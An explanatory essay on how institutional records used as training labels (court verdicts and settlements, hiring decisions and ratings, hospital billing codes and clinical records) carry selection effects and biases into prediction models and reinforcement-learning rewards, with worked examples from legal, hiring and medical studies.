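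Imagine 1,000 such disputes. The plaintiff would clearly win 600 and clearly lose 200, and the other 200 are close and would split evenly. If every dispute went to trial, plaintiffs would win 70% of them. Suppose instead that half of the close disputes and only 5% of the clear ones reach judgment. The court then decides 140 cases, 100 of them close, and plaintiffs win 80, or 57%. A model trained on those judgments learns mostly from close cases and underestimates how often a typical plaintiff is in the right.

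Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials when both sides have equal amounts at stake. Klerman and Lee report that most studies find a different figure. Strictly, the prediction applies only in the limit where the parties' estimates are almost perfect and nearly every case settles. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to that limit because only about 1% of cases went to trial. But judges decide many other cases without a trial, and a better estimate of the American settlement rate is around two thirds. In other countries it is often 20% or lower.

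The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample, has held up much better. The most direct evidence comes from a study of medical malpractice by Studdert and Mello, in which experts reviewed the files of settled and tried claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims that did not involve one. If there were equal numbers of each, claims with an error would make up about 30% of the trials. Malpractice verdicts therefore leave out most of the best examples for teaching a model what bad treatment looks like, because the doctors' side settled those claims.

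Selection for trial can also favour strong claims. Klerman studied private prosecutions in thirteenth-century England, where judges stopped respecting settlements and began asking juries for verdicts in settled cases too. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled, but only 37% in the settled ones. Helland, Klerman and Lee studied New York City cases in which the plaintiff's lawyer worked for a share of the money recovered. They found that settlements were worth almost the same as the awards plaintiffs could expect at trial. A developer therefore can't correct for settlement with one standard adjustment.

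### Facts that the court wrote afterwards

Researchers in a field called legal judgment prediction train models to forecast court decisions, and published judgments supply both the inputs and the labels.

For Chinese criminal cases, according to *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (2023), the input is a short description of the facts, and the label consists of the article of law that applied, the charge and the prison term. This format has no obvious place for an acquittal. Chinese civil datasets are similar. In one task from *LAiW* (2023), a set of tests for Chinese legal language models, the input is the court's description of the facts and a plaintiff's claim, and the label is whether the court granted the claim in full, in part or not at all.

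Datasets from the European Court of Human Rights also use published judgments, which have separate sections for the procedure, the facts, the law and the outcome. In a typical dataset, the input is the facts section and the label is whether the Court found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. These labels are selective too, because the Court rejects most applications as inadmissible without ruling on whether there was a violation.

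The legal scholar Masha Medvedeva and her co-authors object that a lawyer does not have these "facts" before a ruling. The court usually writes them for the judgment, when it already knows how it will decide. A judge might write that officers beat an applicant if she believes him, but only that he alleged a beating if she doubts him. She may also leave out details that turned out not to matter. A model can use such choices to predict the decision, much as the sepsis model used doctors' orders that showed they already suspected an infection.

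*Legal Fact Prediction* also argues that predicting judgments from legal facts is impractical, because judges usually settle those facts only when they reach a judgment. The paper proposes that a model first use the parties' evidence to predict which facts the judge will find.

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Many of the papers gave the model text from the final judgment that contained the verdict, and only 12 (7%) actually predicted decisions.

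*Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) shows that removing the court's reasoning helps but does not solve the problem. Its dataset leaves out the legal considerations and uses only the facts section, because a prediction has little value once the court has done most of the work. Several court clerks estimated that the facts take about 10% of the time spent drafting a decision and the considerations 85%. But in criminal cases the facts take about 45%, so the court has done nearly half of the drafting by the time the model's input is available. The facts also become more general and condensed at higher levels of appeal, which gives the court more room to decide what to include.

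### Models rewarded for matching verdicts

More recent systems are language models that developers reward for reaching the court's answer. *LegalEvolver* (2026) trains a model to plan its analysis of a Chinese criminal case, consult tools and then give a judgment. The model first learns from 19,111 worked examples of single steps, then goes through reinforcement learning on 1,448 cases. The reward is a weighted combination of scores for the law article, the charge and the prison term.

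The reward stage helped moderately. On two collections of Chinese cases, it raised the system's average across four performance measures from 58.5 to 61.5, with gains of 1.5 to 4.3 points on the individual measures. Most of the system's ability to match verdicts therefore came from its underlying model, worked examples and tools.

*JPO* (Juris Policy Optimization, 2026) also rewards the steps between the facts and the sentence, training models to connect the facts to a statute, the statute to a charge and the charge to a sentence. It reports better predictions and reasoning than strong competing methods on three Chinese benchmarks and with several open-source models. It performs less well when a case has several defendants and the model has to work out who did what.

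The explanations that a model learns from can also depend on the recorded verdict. In *JPO*, a "teacher" model wrote the explanations after seeing the correct answer, and *JPO* acknowledges that they may be after-the-fact justifications. If a court convicted an innocent man, the teacher would have to explain why the facts supported his conviction, and the student would learn that explanation as good legal reasoning. *JPO* also tested whether its models changed their answers when a decisive fact changed. After training, they did so more reliably but still failed in some cases. A model whose answer stays the same may be matching the usual verdict for that type of case.

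Not all reinforcement learning for legal models uses verdicts in this way. The *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes rewards for putting a document in the format that each legal task requires, to make answers easier to read and explain. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes training models to translate law into formal code, with rewards from a program that checks the result using tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples.

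That proposal comes closer to rewarding what the law requires. Neither a court's mistake in one case nor a bargain between the parties would automatically become the correct answer. But somebody has to write the commentary, and legal experts disagree. Formal code also can't determine whether a witness was lying, so a model trained this way would still need someone to establish the facts.

### Forecasting what a court will do

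A lawyer who wants to predict whether her client will win can reasonably set aside much of this criticism. The court's decision is the outcome she needs to predict, even if the court gets the law or the facts wrong. For her purpose, the conviction of an innocent man is a correct label. Her client needs to know the risk of a wrongful conviction, and a model trained on a more accurate record of who was guilty would underestimate that risk.

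*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) reports a fair test of such forecasting. The model used only documents filed before the outcome, was tested on later cases than those in its training data, and could predict a settlement as well as a win or a loss. Its forecasts were correct for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common outcome. Its most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were correct for 95% to 97% of documents, but they covered only about 5% of all documents. The outcomes of comparable earlier cases were the strongest predictor.

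These results support the forecasting defence but also show that its conditions are hard to meet. Most of the datasets described above fail the first condition because their inputs did not exist before the decision. Leaving out settlements is another failure, because a client who has just filed a claim needs to know how likely it is to settle. Forecasts can also go out of date when the rules change. A model trained on federal crack cases from before 2010 would have predicted a recorded weight of 280 to 290 grams in about five of every 1,000 cases, but the figure after the reform was 38.

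Even a good forecaster has trouble predicting what would happen if a criminal defendant refused a plea offer, which is what the defendant most needs to know. Only about 2% of federal cases end in a sentence after trial, and the defendants in those cases chose to take that risk. They may have faced weaker evidence or received worse plea offers than the people who pleaded guilty. The same difficulty arises in predicting heart-test results for patients whom doctors never tested.

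This justification does not extend to a judge who has to decide the case. She needs to know what the evidence proves and what the law requires, and other judges' probable willingness to convict is not evidence against the defendant. If prosecutors attribute larger amounts of crack to Black and Hispanic defendants, an accurate model will forecast longer sentences for them. A defence lawyer could use that forecast to prepare her client or challenge the drug weight. A judge who took it as a recommendation would be adding the prosecutors' bias to her sentence, which could then become a label for the next model.

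## Hiring decisions, performance ratings and job tenure

An employer wants to know how well each applicant would do the job, but it can observe only the people it hires. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company interviewed 5.4% of applicants, made offers to 1.1% and hired 0.6%. Of the nearly 49,000 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, only 296 had a performance rating. A developer can therefore use recruiters' quick decisions as labels for every applicant, or use labels based on actual work for very few of them.

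### Who produces each label

| Label | Who decides | What they gain or risk | Who never gets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | Recruiter | Clears a pile of applications, but a bad choice wastes colleagues' time | No one who applied |
| Hired | Hiring team, then the applicant | The team gets help but has to work with its choice; the applicant may have better offers | Applicants without an interview |
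| Rated well | Supervisor | A good rating avoids an argument, while a poor one needs defending | Everyone not hired, and people who leave before a review |
| Promoted | Managers | They fill a senior post but may lose a good subordinate | Everyone not hired |
| Stayed | Employee and employer | The employee keeps a wage, and the employer avoids the cost of a replacement | Everyone not hired, and recent hires |

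Recruiters have little time for each decision. Li and colleagues cite a study of hiring for software jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. In *Delegation in Hiring*, Cowgill and Perkowski (2024) describe how recruiters at outside firms have to satisfy the employer and also anticipate which candidates will accept an offer. These recruiters may pass over an excellent applicant because they expect her to go elsewhere.

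The "hired" label also combines the company's decision to make an offer with the candidate's decision to accept it. About half the offers in Li and colleagues' data did not lead to a hire, so a model that predicts hiring counts many candidates as failures even though the company wanted them.

Job tenure is an unreliable measure of an employee's ability, though it seems more objective because payroll records show when someone left. A talented employee may leave for a better job, and a mediocre one may stay because nobody else will hire him. If a company treats its older staff badly and they resign, a model trained on tenure will learn to score older applicants lower, even though the payroll dates are all correct.

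### Amazon's résumé tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that relied on five people familiar with the project, describes the best-known failure of a hiring model. Starting in 2014, an Amazon team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, and the tool rated applicants from one to five stars.

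By 2015 Amazon had realised that its résumé-scoring tool was not gender-neutral for technical jobs. The tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Dastin reports that the tool learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men, but does not identify the label, although people often describe the tool as a model trained on past hires. The likely reason for a penalty on the word "women's" depends on what the label was. If the models scored applicants by their resemblance to past applicants, the shortage of women's résumés could by itself have produced the penalty. If they predicted whom Amazon had hired, the shortage would mainly have made predictions about women less certain, and a consistent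 penalty would suggest that Amazon had hired women less often than men with similar résumés. Adding more women's résumés would help in the first case but not in the second.

Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but they could still have discriminated in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

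### Choosing applicants in order to learn about them

Li and colleagues describe two common ways to train a hiring model. One predicts whether a recruiter will interview an applicant, and the other predicts hiring but enters a zero for everyone who was not interviewed. They rejected both methods for their main models because the methods confuse a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision, and because Rambachan and Roth had found that such labels tend to produce more bias against racial minorities. Li and colleagues instead trained their models on the 2,617 people the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and predicted which of them it hired.

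For comparison, they built a model that imitated the recruiters. It ranked a random interviewed applicant above a random rejected one 77% of the time. The hiring model ranked a random hire above another interviewee only 64% of the time, so the recruiters' choices were easier to predict than the hiring team's. The recruiters' choices were also a poor guide to whom the team would hire. The company had hired 16.7% of the interviewees whom only the hiring model ranked in its top half, and 7.5% of those whom only the imitation model ranked in its top half.

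A model trained on past interviews still knows little about kinds of applicant whom the company rarely interviewed. Li and colleagues therefore tested a *contextual bandit*, a method that sometimes chooses an uncertain option because the result will improve later choices. It scores an applicant with features X as:

score = predicted chance of hiring + α · B(X), where B(X) = √[(X − X̄)′ V<sup>−1</sup> (X − X̄)]

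The bonus, B, is large for someone who differs from the average applicant, X̄, on features that vary little in the training data. V measures how much each feature varies, and α was 1.96.

Suppose, in a simplified model with one feature, that 50 of 1,000 past interviewees studied theatre. The bonus, multiplied by 1.96, adds 27 percentage points to a theatre graduate's score and about one point to anyone else's. A theatre graduate with a 10% predicted chance of being hired would score 37% and get an interview ahead of someone with a 20% chance. After the company interviews 200 more theatre graduates, the model adds only 11 points to a theatre graduate's score. If those interviewees turned out to be weak candidates, the predicted chance for theatre graduates would also fall, and the model would stop selecting them for interviews.

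The researchers applied both methods to people who applied from January 2018 to April 2019, choosing as many interviewees as the recruiters had.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model that predicts hiring | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with a bonus for uncertainty | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of the applicants in this period were Black or Hispanic. Both models seem to choose much better than the recruiters by the company's own standard, but the ordinary one more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The bandit model's bonus raised that share without a racial target. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the bandit model, the share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. With racial quotas, only about 10% of the ordinary model's choices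 would have led to a hire, probably because it had to fill each quota from every batch of 100 applicants, regardless of how strong the candidates in that batch were.

The last column assumes that applicants who weren't interviewed would have done as well as similar applicants who were. That kind of assumption failed in the heart study because doctors saw things that were missing from the data. It is safer here because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the information the models had. The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot quality that the data missed, the strict ones should have chosen better interviewees, but the people they chose were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient recruiters.

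However, the label in every comparison is the company's own decision. The hiring team grades candidates partly on "cultural fit" and then votes, so a model could score well by learning the team's prejudices. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they measure quality by the firm's revealed preferences. They also looked at job performance, but had ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Hires favoured by the imitation model were less likely to get a top rating, while the hiring model's scores had no clear relationship with ratings. This is weak evidence that recruiters were not passing over candidates who were likely to be hired to find better workers.

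### Why inconsistent recruiters can help a model

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a model in live hiring. A large company trained the model on four years of applications for software engineering jobs. The label, which Li and colleagues avoided, was 1 for people who had received an offer and 0 for everyone else, including those who never had an interview.

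The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 got an interview automatically, and recruiters screened the rest as usual. Neither the candidates nor their interviewers knew about the experiment. This design let Cowgill estimate how well candidates did when the model chose them but recruiters would have rejected them.

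About 37% of these people passed their interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters favoured, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. This is a crude measure, since good programmers may write less code, but colleagues reviewed every contribution and the company did not reward people for how many lines they wrote.

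Cowgill explains how a model trained on biased decisions could improve on them. His theory has a recruiter who repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. One type of candidate is more likely to pass, but the recruiter prefers the other. Call the pass rates p₁ for the stronger type and p₀ for the weaker type, and let q be how often the recruiter picks the stronger candidate. Because everyone without an interview gets a zero, the model learns a success rate of q·p₁ for the stronger type and (1 − q)·p₀ for the weaker type. It will choose the stronger type if:

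q·p₁ > (1 − q)·p₀

If recruiters always acted on their bias, q would be zero and the records would contain no successes by the stronger type. But recruiters' moods and tastes vary. This variation, which Cowgill calls noise, gives some of the stronger candidates a chance to succeed on record. Suppose recruiters prefer graduates of famous colleges, who pass 20% of their interviews, to graduates of little-known colleges, who pass 60%.

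| | Less consistent recruiters | More consistent recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| How often they pick the little-known college | 30% | 20% |
| Recorded success, little-known college | 18% | 12% |
| Recorded success, famous college | 14% | 16% |
| College type the model always picks | Little-known | Famous |
| Interviews passed when recruiters choose | 32% | 28% |
| Interviews passed when the model chooses | 60% | 20% |

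In the last column, the model is worse than the biased recruiters it learned from, because it removes the occasional lapses in their bias that let better candidates in. It would also look convincing in testing, since Cowgill shows that a model fits past records best when recruiters were consistently biased. A developer who selects data for predictive accuracy may therefore choose the data that lock in the bias. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill 2019), an earlier version of the theory, adds that experts' labels may make poor training data if the experts are too consistent.

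Noise in choosing candidates helps less if interviewers also mark them unfairly. If interviewers failed 30% of the graduates from little-known colleges who deserved to pass, the 18% in the table would fall to 12.6%, and the model would switch to favouring famous colleges. If they failed more than two thirds of these graduates, the model would favour famous colleges even if recruiters had picked candidates by tossing a coin.

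The experiment provides stronger evidence for Cowgill's claim that such a model can outperform recruiters than for his explanation of why. He reports in the introduction that the strongest effects came from candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, but the paper is a draft, and its results sections on this question contain only headings.

The two studies' results for minorities also seem to conflict. Cowgill reports that his model increased the hiring of racial minorities, women and graduates of non-elite colleges, whereas the ordinary model in Li and colleagues' study chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. One reason may be that Cowgill's experiment only added interviews, while Li and colleagues kept the number fixed, so each new interviewee displaced someone. Another possible reason, which Cowgill raises, is that recruiters may be inconsistent about college subjects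 or grades but too consistent about race or gender for a model to learn to correct their bias.

Using a model can also reduce the inconsistency in recruiters' decisions that made the model useful. Recruiters who did not know the model's choices agreed with 60% of them, excluding applicants who had withdrawn. When the company told recruiters what the model had chosen, they agreed with 85%. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI systems that favoured certain races, and concluded that biased recommendations limit human agency. If recruiters mostly follow the model, a developer will learn little from their later decisions that the model did not already contain.

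### Ratings of performance and potential

Labels recorded after hiring avoid some of these problems, but they depend on supervisors. Personnel psychologists call a measure of success at work a *criterion*, and they have long struggled with the "criterion problem": no available measure captures everything an employer means by good work. A criterion can be deficient, leaving out part of the job, as sales figures omit the help a salesperson gives colleagues. It can also be contaminated by things outside the worker's control, such as a rich or poor sales territory. A supervisor's rating can cover more of the job than sales figures, but it also reflects the supervisor's likes and dislikes.

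Ratings of "potential" are especially prone to error, because a supervisor has to guess how an employee would do in a job the employee has never held. Li and colleagues cite research by Benson and co-authors which found that managers wrongly judge women to have less potential within the firm. Such judgements can influence promotions, and a model trained on promotions would then learn to predict fewer of them for women. Its predictions could be accurate for as long as managers kept making the same mistake.

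Ratings can also depend on what other information the rater has. In a field experiment reported by the economist Mallory Avery, evaluators' assessments disadvantaged female applicants, but the gap closed when evaluators saw the applicants' AI scores. This shows that a score can change the human rating that a developer might later use to check it. The evaluators were judging applicants, so the result does not show how supervisors would rate employees.

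American regulators anticipated this difficulty in 1978, when four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, an employer could defend a test that rejected one group much more often than another by showing that test scores were related to a criterion of job performance. The Guidelines warned that supervisors' ratings could be biased and told employers to examine every criterion for anything that would unfairly alter a group's scores. They also told employers to keep test scores from influencing the performance judgements used to validate the test. Employers could use length of service as a criterion if they showed that it mattered to the job.

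As a rough test, the Guidelines generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four fifths of the most successful group's rate. Li and colleagues' figures imply that recruiters interviewed about 4.0% of Black and Hispanic applicants combined and 6.8% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.60. With the ordinary model, the ratio would be 0.22. The bandit model would also fail the test, but for Asian applicants, interviewing about 4.2% of them and 10.4% of Black and Hispanic applicants. An employer using any of the three methods might have to show that its choices predicted good work, and a correlation with its own hiring votes would be weak proof.

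In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional disparities of this kind, but applicants could still sue. In the closely watched lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and been rejected every time. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue the claim that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go forward as a collective action that other applicants over 40 could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

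### What studies of AI screening compare it with

Many studies of language models in hiring test for unequal treatment, so they don't have to choose an outcome label. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* (2025) summarises a large randomised experiment on gender and racial bias in five leading language models. A researcher can give a model two equivalent résumés that suggest different races or genders and compare the scores, without knowing who would have done the job well. This can reveal discrimination but not whether the scores are useful, since a model that gave every applicant the same score would pass.

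Researchers need an outcome to test whether a tool picks good workers. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on recorded interviews and AI assessment, found that an AI tool predicted applicants' later success in the labour market substantially better than human recruiters did. Later employment is a better check than the first recruiter's opinion because it depends on other people's decisions, but those people are mostly recruiters and managers too. If employers generally undervalue the same applicants, a tool that shares their preferences will appear to have predicted success.

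## Language models rewarded for matching the record

After a language model has learned to write fluent text, developers usually train it further by rewarding some of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer uses its predictions as the reward. With an outcome-based reward, a program compares the model's answer with a recorded outcome and scores closer matches higher, so no one has to rate the answers.

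Raters may favour long or confident answers, and a doctor who rates medical advice will probably favour the tests and treatments she would have chosen herself. If she gives too much weight to chest pain, as the emergency doctors in the heart study did, a model trained on her ratings will probably do the same. Rewarding a model for predicting what later happened to patients would not encourage this mistake.

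Outcome-based rewards have worked well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer or run the code. In medicine, a program can usually check only whether an answer matches the patient's record. If a hospital has billed for a disease the patient never had, a model that names that disease receives the full reward.

### A reward for the codes on file

In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to read a hospital discharge summary and list the patient's diagnosis and procedure codes. Their data came from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two research databases of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To their knowledge, they were the first to use reinforcement learning to train a text-generating model for this task.

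The models first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to reproduce the codes on file for each summary. They then wrote answers of their own and received a reward called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of the model's codes that are on file, and recall (R) is the share of the codes on file that the model listed. A perfect match scores 1, and an answer without readable codes scores 0.

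The reward stage used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers to one summary, a program scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change an answer's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself.

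Suppose a summary supports codes A, B and C, but the file holds A, B and D. The coder may have overlooked C and copied D from an old list of problems, or D may pay better. If the model writes one answer with A, B and C and another with A, B and D, the first earns 0.67 because two of its three codes are on file, and the second earns 1. The average is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Training then lowers the probability of the answer that the summary supports and raises the probability of the one that matches the file.

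A group of four answers shows which smaller changes the reward encourages.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 67% | 67% | 0.67 | −1.37 |
| A, B | 100% | 67% | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| A, B, C, D | 75% | 100% | 0.86 | +0.22 |
| A, B, D | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | +1.41 |

The correct answer gets the lowest score. Leaving out C, an illness the patient has, raises the score to 0.80. Keeping C and adding D, which the summary does not support, raises it to 0.86.

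One file like this will barely affect a model that learns from thousands. If nothing in the summary points to D, the model also cannot predict when to add it. A model can learn a coding habit that follows a pattern, for example if coders add D whenever a summary mentions a certain drug.

Wang and colleagues report the following F1 scores for their larger model, Qwen3-4B, when choosing from the full set of codes. The scores are pooled across all codes in the test set and range from 0 to 100. PLM-ICD is an older kind of system that scores every possible code instead of writing a list.

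| Method | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from prompting alone | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.8 | 52.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| PLM-ICD | 59.7 | 59.6 |

On MIMIC-III, GRPO raised recall from 39% to 51% and precision from 55% to 63%. This could be useful to a hospital that wants a draft of the codes its own staff would assign. However, F1 does not show whether the model has become better at understanding patients' illnesses or at predicting the hospital's coders.

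Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, which also taught the model how often each code appears in the records. The model may have learned many of the hospital's coding habits before it received any reward. The penalty for drifting from a reference version of the model would then help preserve those habits.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues focused on cases where the model still missed codes on file. They added some of the missed codes to the training prompts and told the model they were confirmed to apply. In the example above, D would be one of them, although the only confirmation is that it is on file. The hints hardly changed the overall score but helped a little with less common codes.

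### Who chose the codes

Wang and colleagues call the codes on file the "gold" set and do not examine how the hospital's staff chose them. In *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the process for another kind of billing code, used to record how demanding an outpatient visit was. The physician picks a code, a professional coder confirms or corrects it, and the coder's version goes on the bill.

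The researchers, who work for the software company Oracle, asked an in-house medical expert to code 117 such visits again. The expert agreed with the professional coder on 52 of them, or 44%. By the expert's standard, a model that matched the coder perfectly would have been wrong on more than half of these visits.

The expert is not necessarily right, because the choice of code depends on judgements such as whether a chronic illness is stable or getting worse, and two careful people can read the same note differently. The 44% also does not apply to the diagnosis codes in MIMIC, which follow other rules. But Nassar and colleagues point out that coding visits too high brings a short-term gain and legal risk, while coding them too low loses revenue. Disagreements over codes may therefore be skewed in the direction an employer prefers, and training on more cases will not remove this kind of error.

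### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient has a disease, and its reward is 1 if its answer matches the record and 0 if it does not. If a clerk gets one record in ten wrong at random, the correct answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and the wrong answer receives 0.1. The difference falls from 1 to 0.8, which may slow training, but the correct answer is still favoured.

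Suppose doctors test only 40% of the sick people in one group, and the record shows everyone else as healthy. For a sick patient in this group, the model earns 0.6 on average for answering "no" and 0.4 for answering "yes". The reward is higher for "no" even if the model can tell from her symptoms that she is sick.

GRPO scores every answer in a group against the same record, so generating more answers does not correct a mistake in that record. In a group of two answers with different scores, the advantages are always −1 and +1, so a wrong record changes the model as strongly as a correct one. Random mistakes cancel out only across many similar cases. A model that trains repeatedly on a few cases may memorise the mistakes instead.

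Random mistakes can also do harm when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients have it, the same clerk's records will list it for 10.8% of patients, and a model rewarded for accurate probabilities would overestimate the risk about elevenfold on average.

Rewarding the best match can also exaggerate a habit. Suppose some summaries support only A and B, but the hospital's coders add D to 60% of them, with no pattern that the model can detect. Listing A and B scores 0.88 on average, because it scores 1 on the unaltered files and 0.80 on the others. Listing A, B and D scores 0.92 on average. A model that maximised its reward would therefore add D every time. If coders added D to only 40% of the files, the same model would never list it. The reward alone favours adding D whenever coders add it to more than half of the files, though the penalty for drifting from the reference version may soften this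 effect. The hiring model that always chose the famous college similarly removed its recruiters' lapses.

### Two sets of labels for the same cases

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the labels used as rewards matter. It used MedCalc-Bench, a public test of whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate one of 55 medical scores. The benchmark's creators had used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and short programs to combine them.

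Some of the resulting labels were wrong in ways that would recur. For example, one program counted the same feature twice when calculating the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Other mistakes looked more like accidents, as when GPT-4 seems to have mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin, a different substance in the blood. Some questions had no sensible answer, such as one asking for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

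Ye and colleagues calculated new labels with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search for scoring rules and run code but could not see the original labels. The model attempted each case five times, and they generally kept an answer if at least four attempts agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the original test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Physicians then worked out the scores for 50 of the most disputed cases. The new labels matched the physicians' scores in 37 of these cases, and the original labels matched them in 10.

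The researchers next trained two copies of a language model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on the same 4,593 cases. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. Before training, both answered 28% of the 50 physician-checked cases correctly. Late in training, the copy rewarded with the new labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%.

Only the labels differed between the two runs, so this is strong evidence that mistakes in a reward can carry over into a model. The copy trained on the original labels also improved by about 10 points, which could easily have persuaded a developer that those labels were good enough. Part of that improvement may have come from learning to give answers in a readable format.

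The 13.5-point difference comes from cases that the researchers selected because the labels disagreed. The difference was 8.7 points on the wider test set of 887 cases, but most of those cases were scored against the new labels, which may have favoured the model trained on them. On three other medical test sets, it was about 1 point. Only one physician worked on each disputed case, and all five Gemini attempts could have repeated the same misinterpretation of a scoring rule.

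Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether the original errors were harmless noise. Their result suggests that many of them instead pushed the model in a particular direction. A third copy, trained on labels with the same number of errors scattered at random, would have shown how much of the damage came from the pattern of the errors and how much from their number. Software made these benchmark labels, and no hospital earned money from them and no court negotiated them. The experiment therefore shows how a model responds to faulty rewards in general, not to the errors that institutional incentives produce.

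### Records of what doctors did next

Diagnosis codes closely reflect an institution's own decisions, because someone chose each one for a bill. Other rewards depend on events that institutions control less, but most medical records mix such events with institutional decisions.

Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-R1*, built a family of language models for analysing patient records, using about 3.5 million training examples from MIMIC-IV and another 300,000 with written reasoning. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, learned 42 tasks in three stages. In the first stage, it learned to predict both the text of patients' records and the answers to questions about them. Records consist largely of tests, prescriptions and transfers that doctors ordered, so a model can learn a hospital's working habits before anyone designs a reward.

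In the second stage, the model learned from GPT-4o's explanations. GPT-4o saw the recorded answer and had to write reasoning that led to it, as the teacher model for Chinese criminal cases did with verdicts. It could leave out any part of the answer it could not justify, and the researchers discarded a case if less than 70% of the answer remained. This may have removed some unsupported diagnoses, but a fluent model can often find a reason for a wrong one.

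The last stage used GRPO with 500 examples per task and eight answers to each. Half of the reward was for the answer's format and half for its accuracy. In 24 of the tasks, an answer counted as accurate if it matched the next recorded event, such as the tests a doctor ordered, the treatment she chose or the diagnosis on file. The reward therefore teaches the model to imitate professional judgement, even though it comes from a record instead of a rater. Liao and colleagues describe these tasks as recommending the next appropriate step, but the model is rewarded for matching what the doctors did, whether or not it was appropriate. If they failed to test a woman with an unusual heart attack, a model that recommended the test would score lower for accuracy.

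In the other 18 tasks, the model predicted events such as death, readmission, a long stay or a transfer to intensive care. These events depend more on the patient's condition, but they also depend on other people's decisions. For a transfer to intensive care, a doctor has to request a bed and one has to be free. A patient counts as readmitted only if she comes back to a hospital whose records the researchers have.

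The 72-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 0.67 on the next-event tasks, compared with 0.35 for the best of the other models, even though those models chose from up to 100 options that included the right ones. On the other tasks, its average AUROC was 0.95, against 0.82 for the next best. Both tests used patients from the hospital that had supplied the training data. The model also did better than other models of similar size on records from Stanford, so it had learned more than one hospital's practices. However, Stanford's doctors work under many of the same American payment rules and professional norms.

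### Survival as a reward

Death seems much harder to manipulate than a billing code. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses survival to help choose treatments for patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the system picks one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its reward is +1 if the patient leaves hospital alive and −1 if the patient dies there, discounted slightly for the time until then.

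The language model learns only to imitate the doses that clinicians gave, and this reward does not train it. The model suggests eight treatments, and a separate numerical model, called a critic, picks the one that it predicts will lead to the best outcome. Pei and colleagues separated the models for two reasons. A patient's survival is a single result that follows many decisions, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. The records also do not show what would have happened if the patient had received a different treatment.

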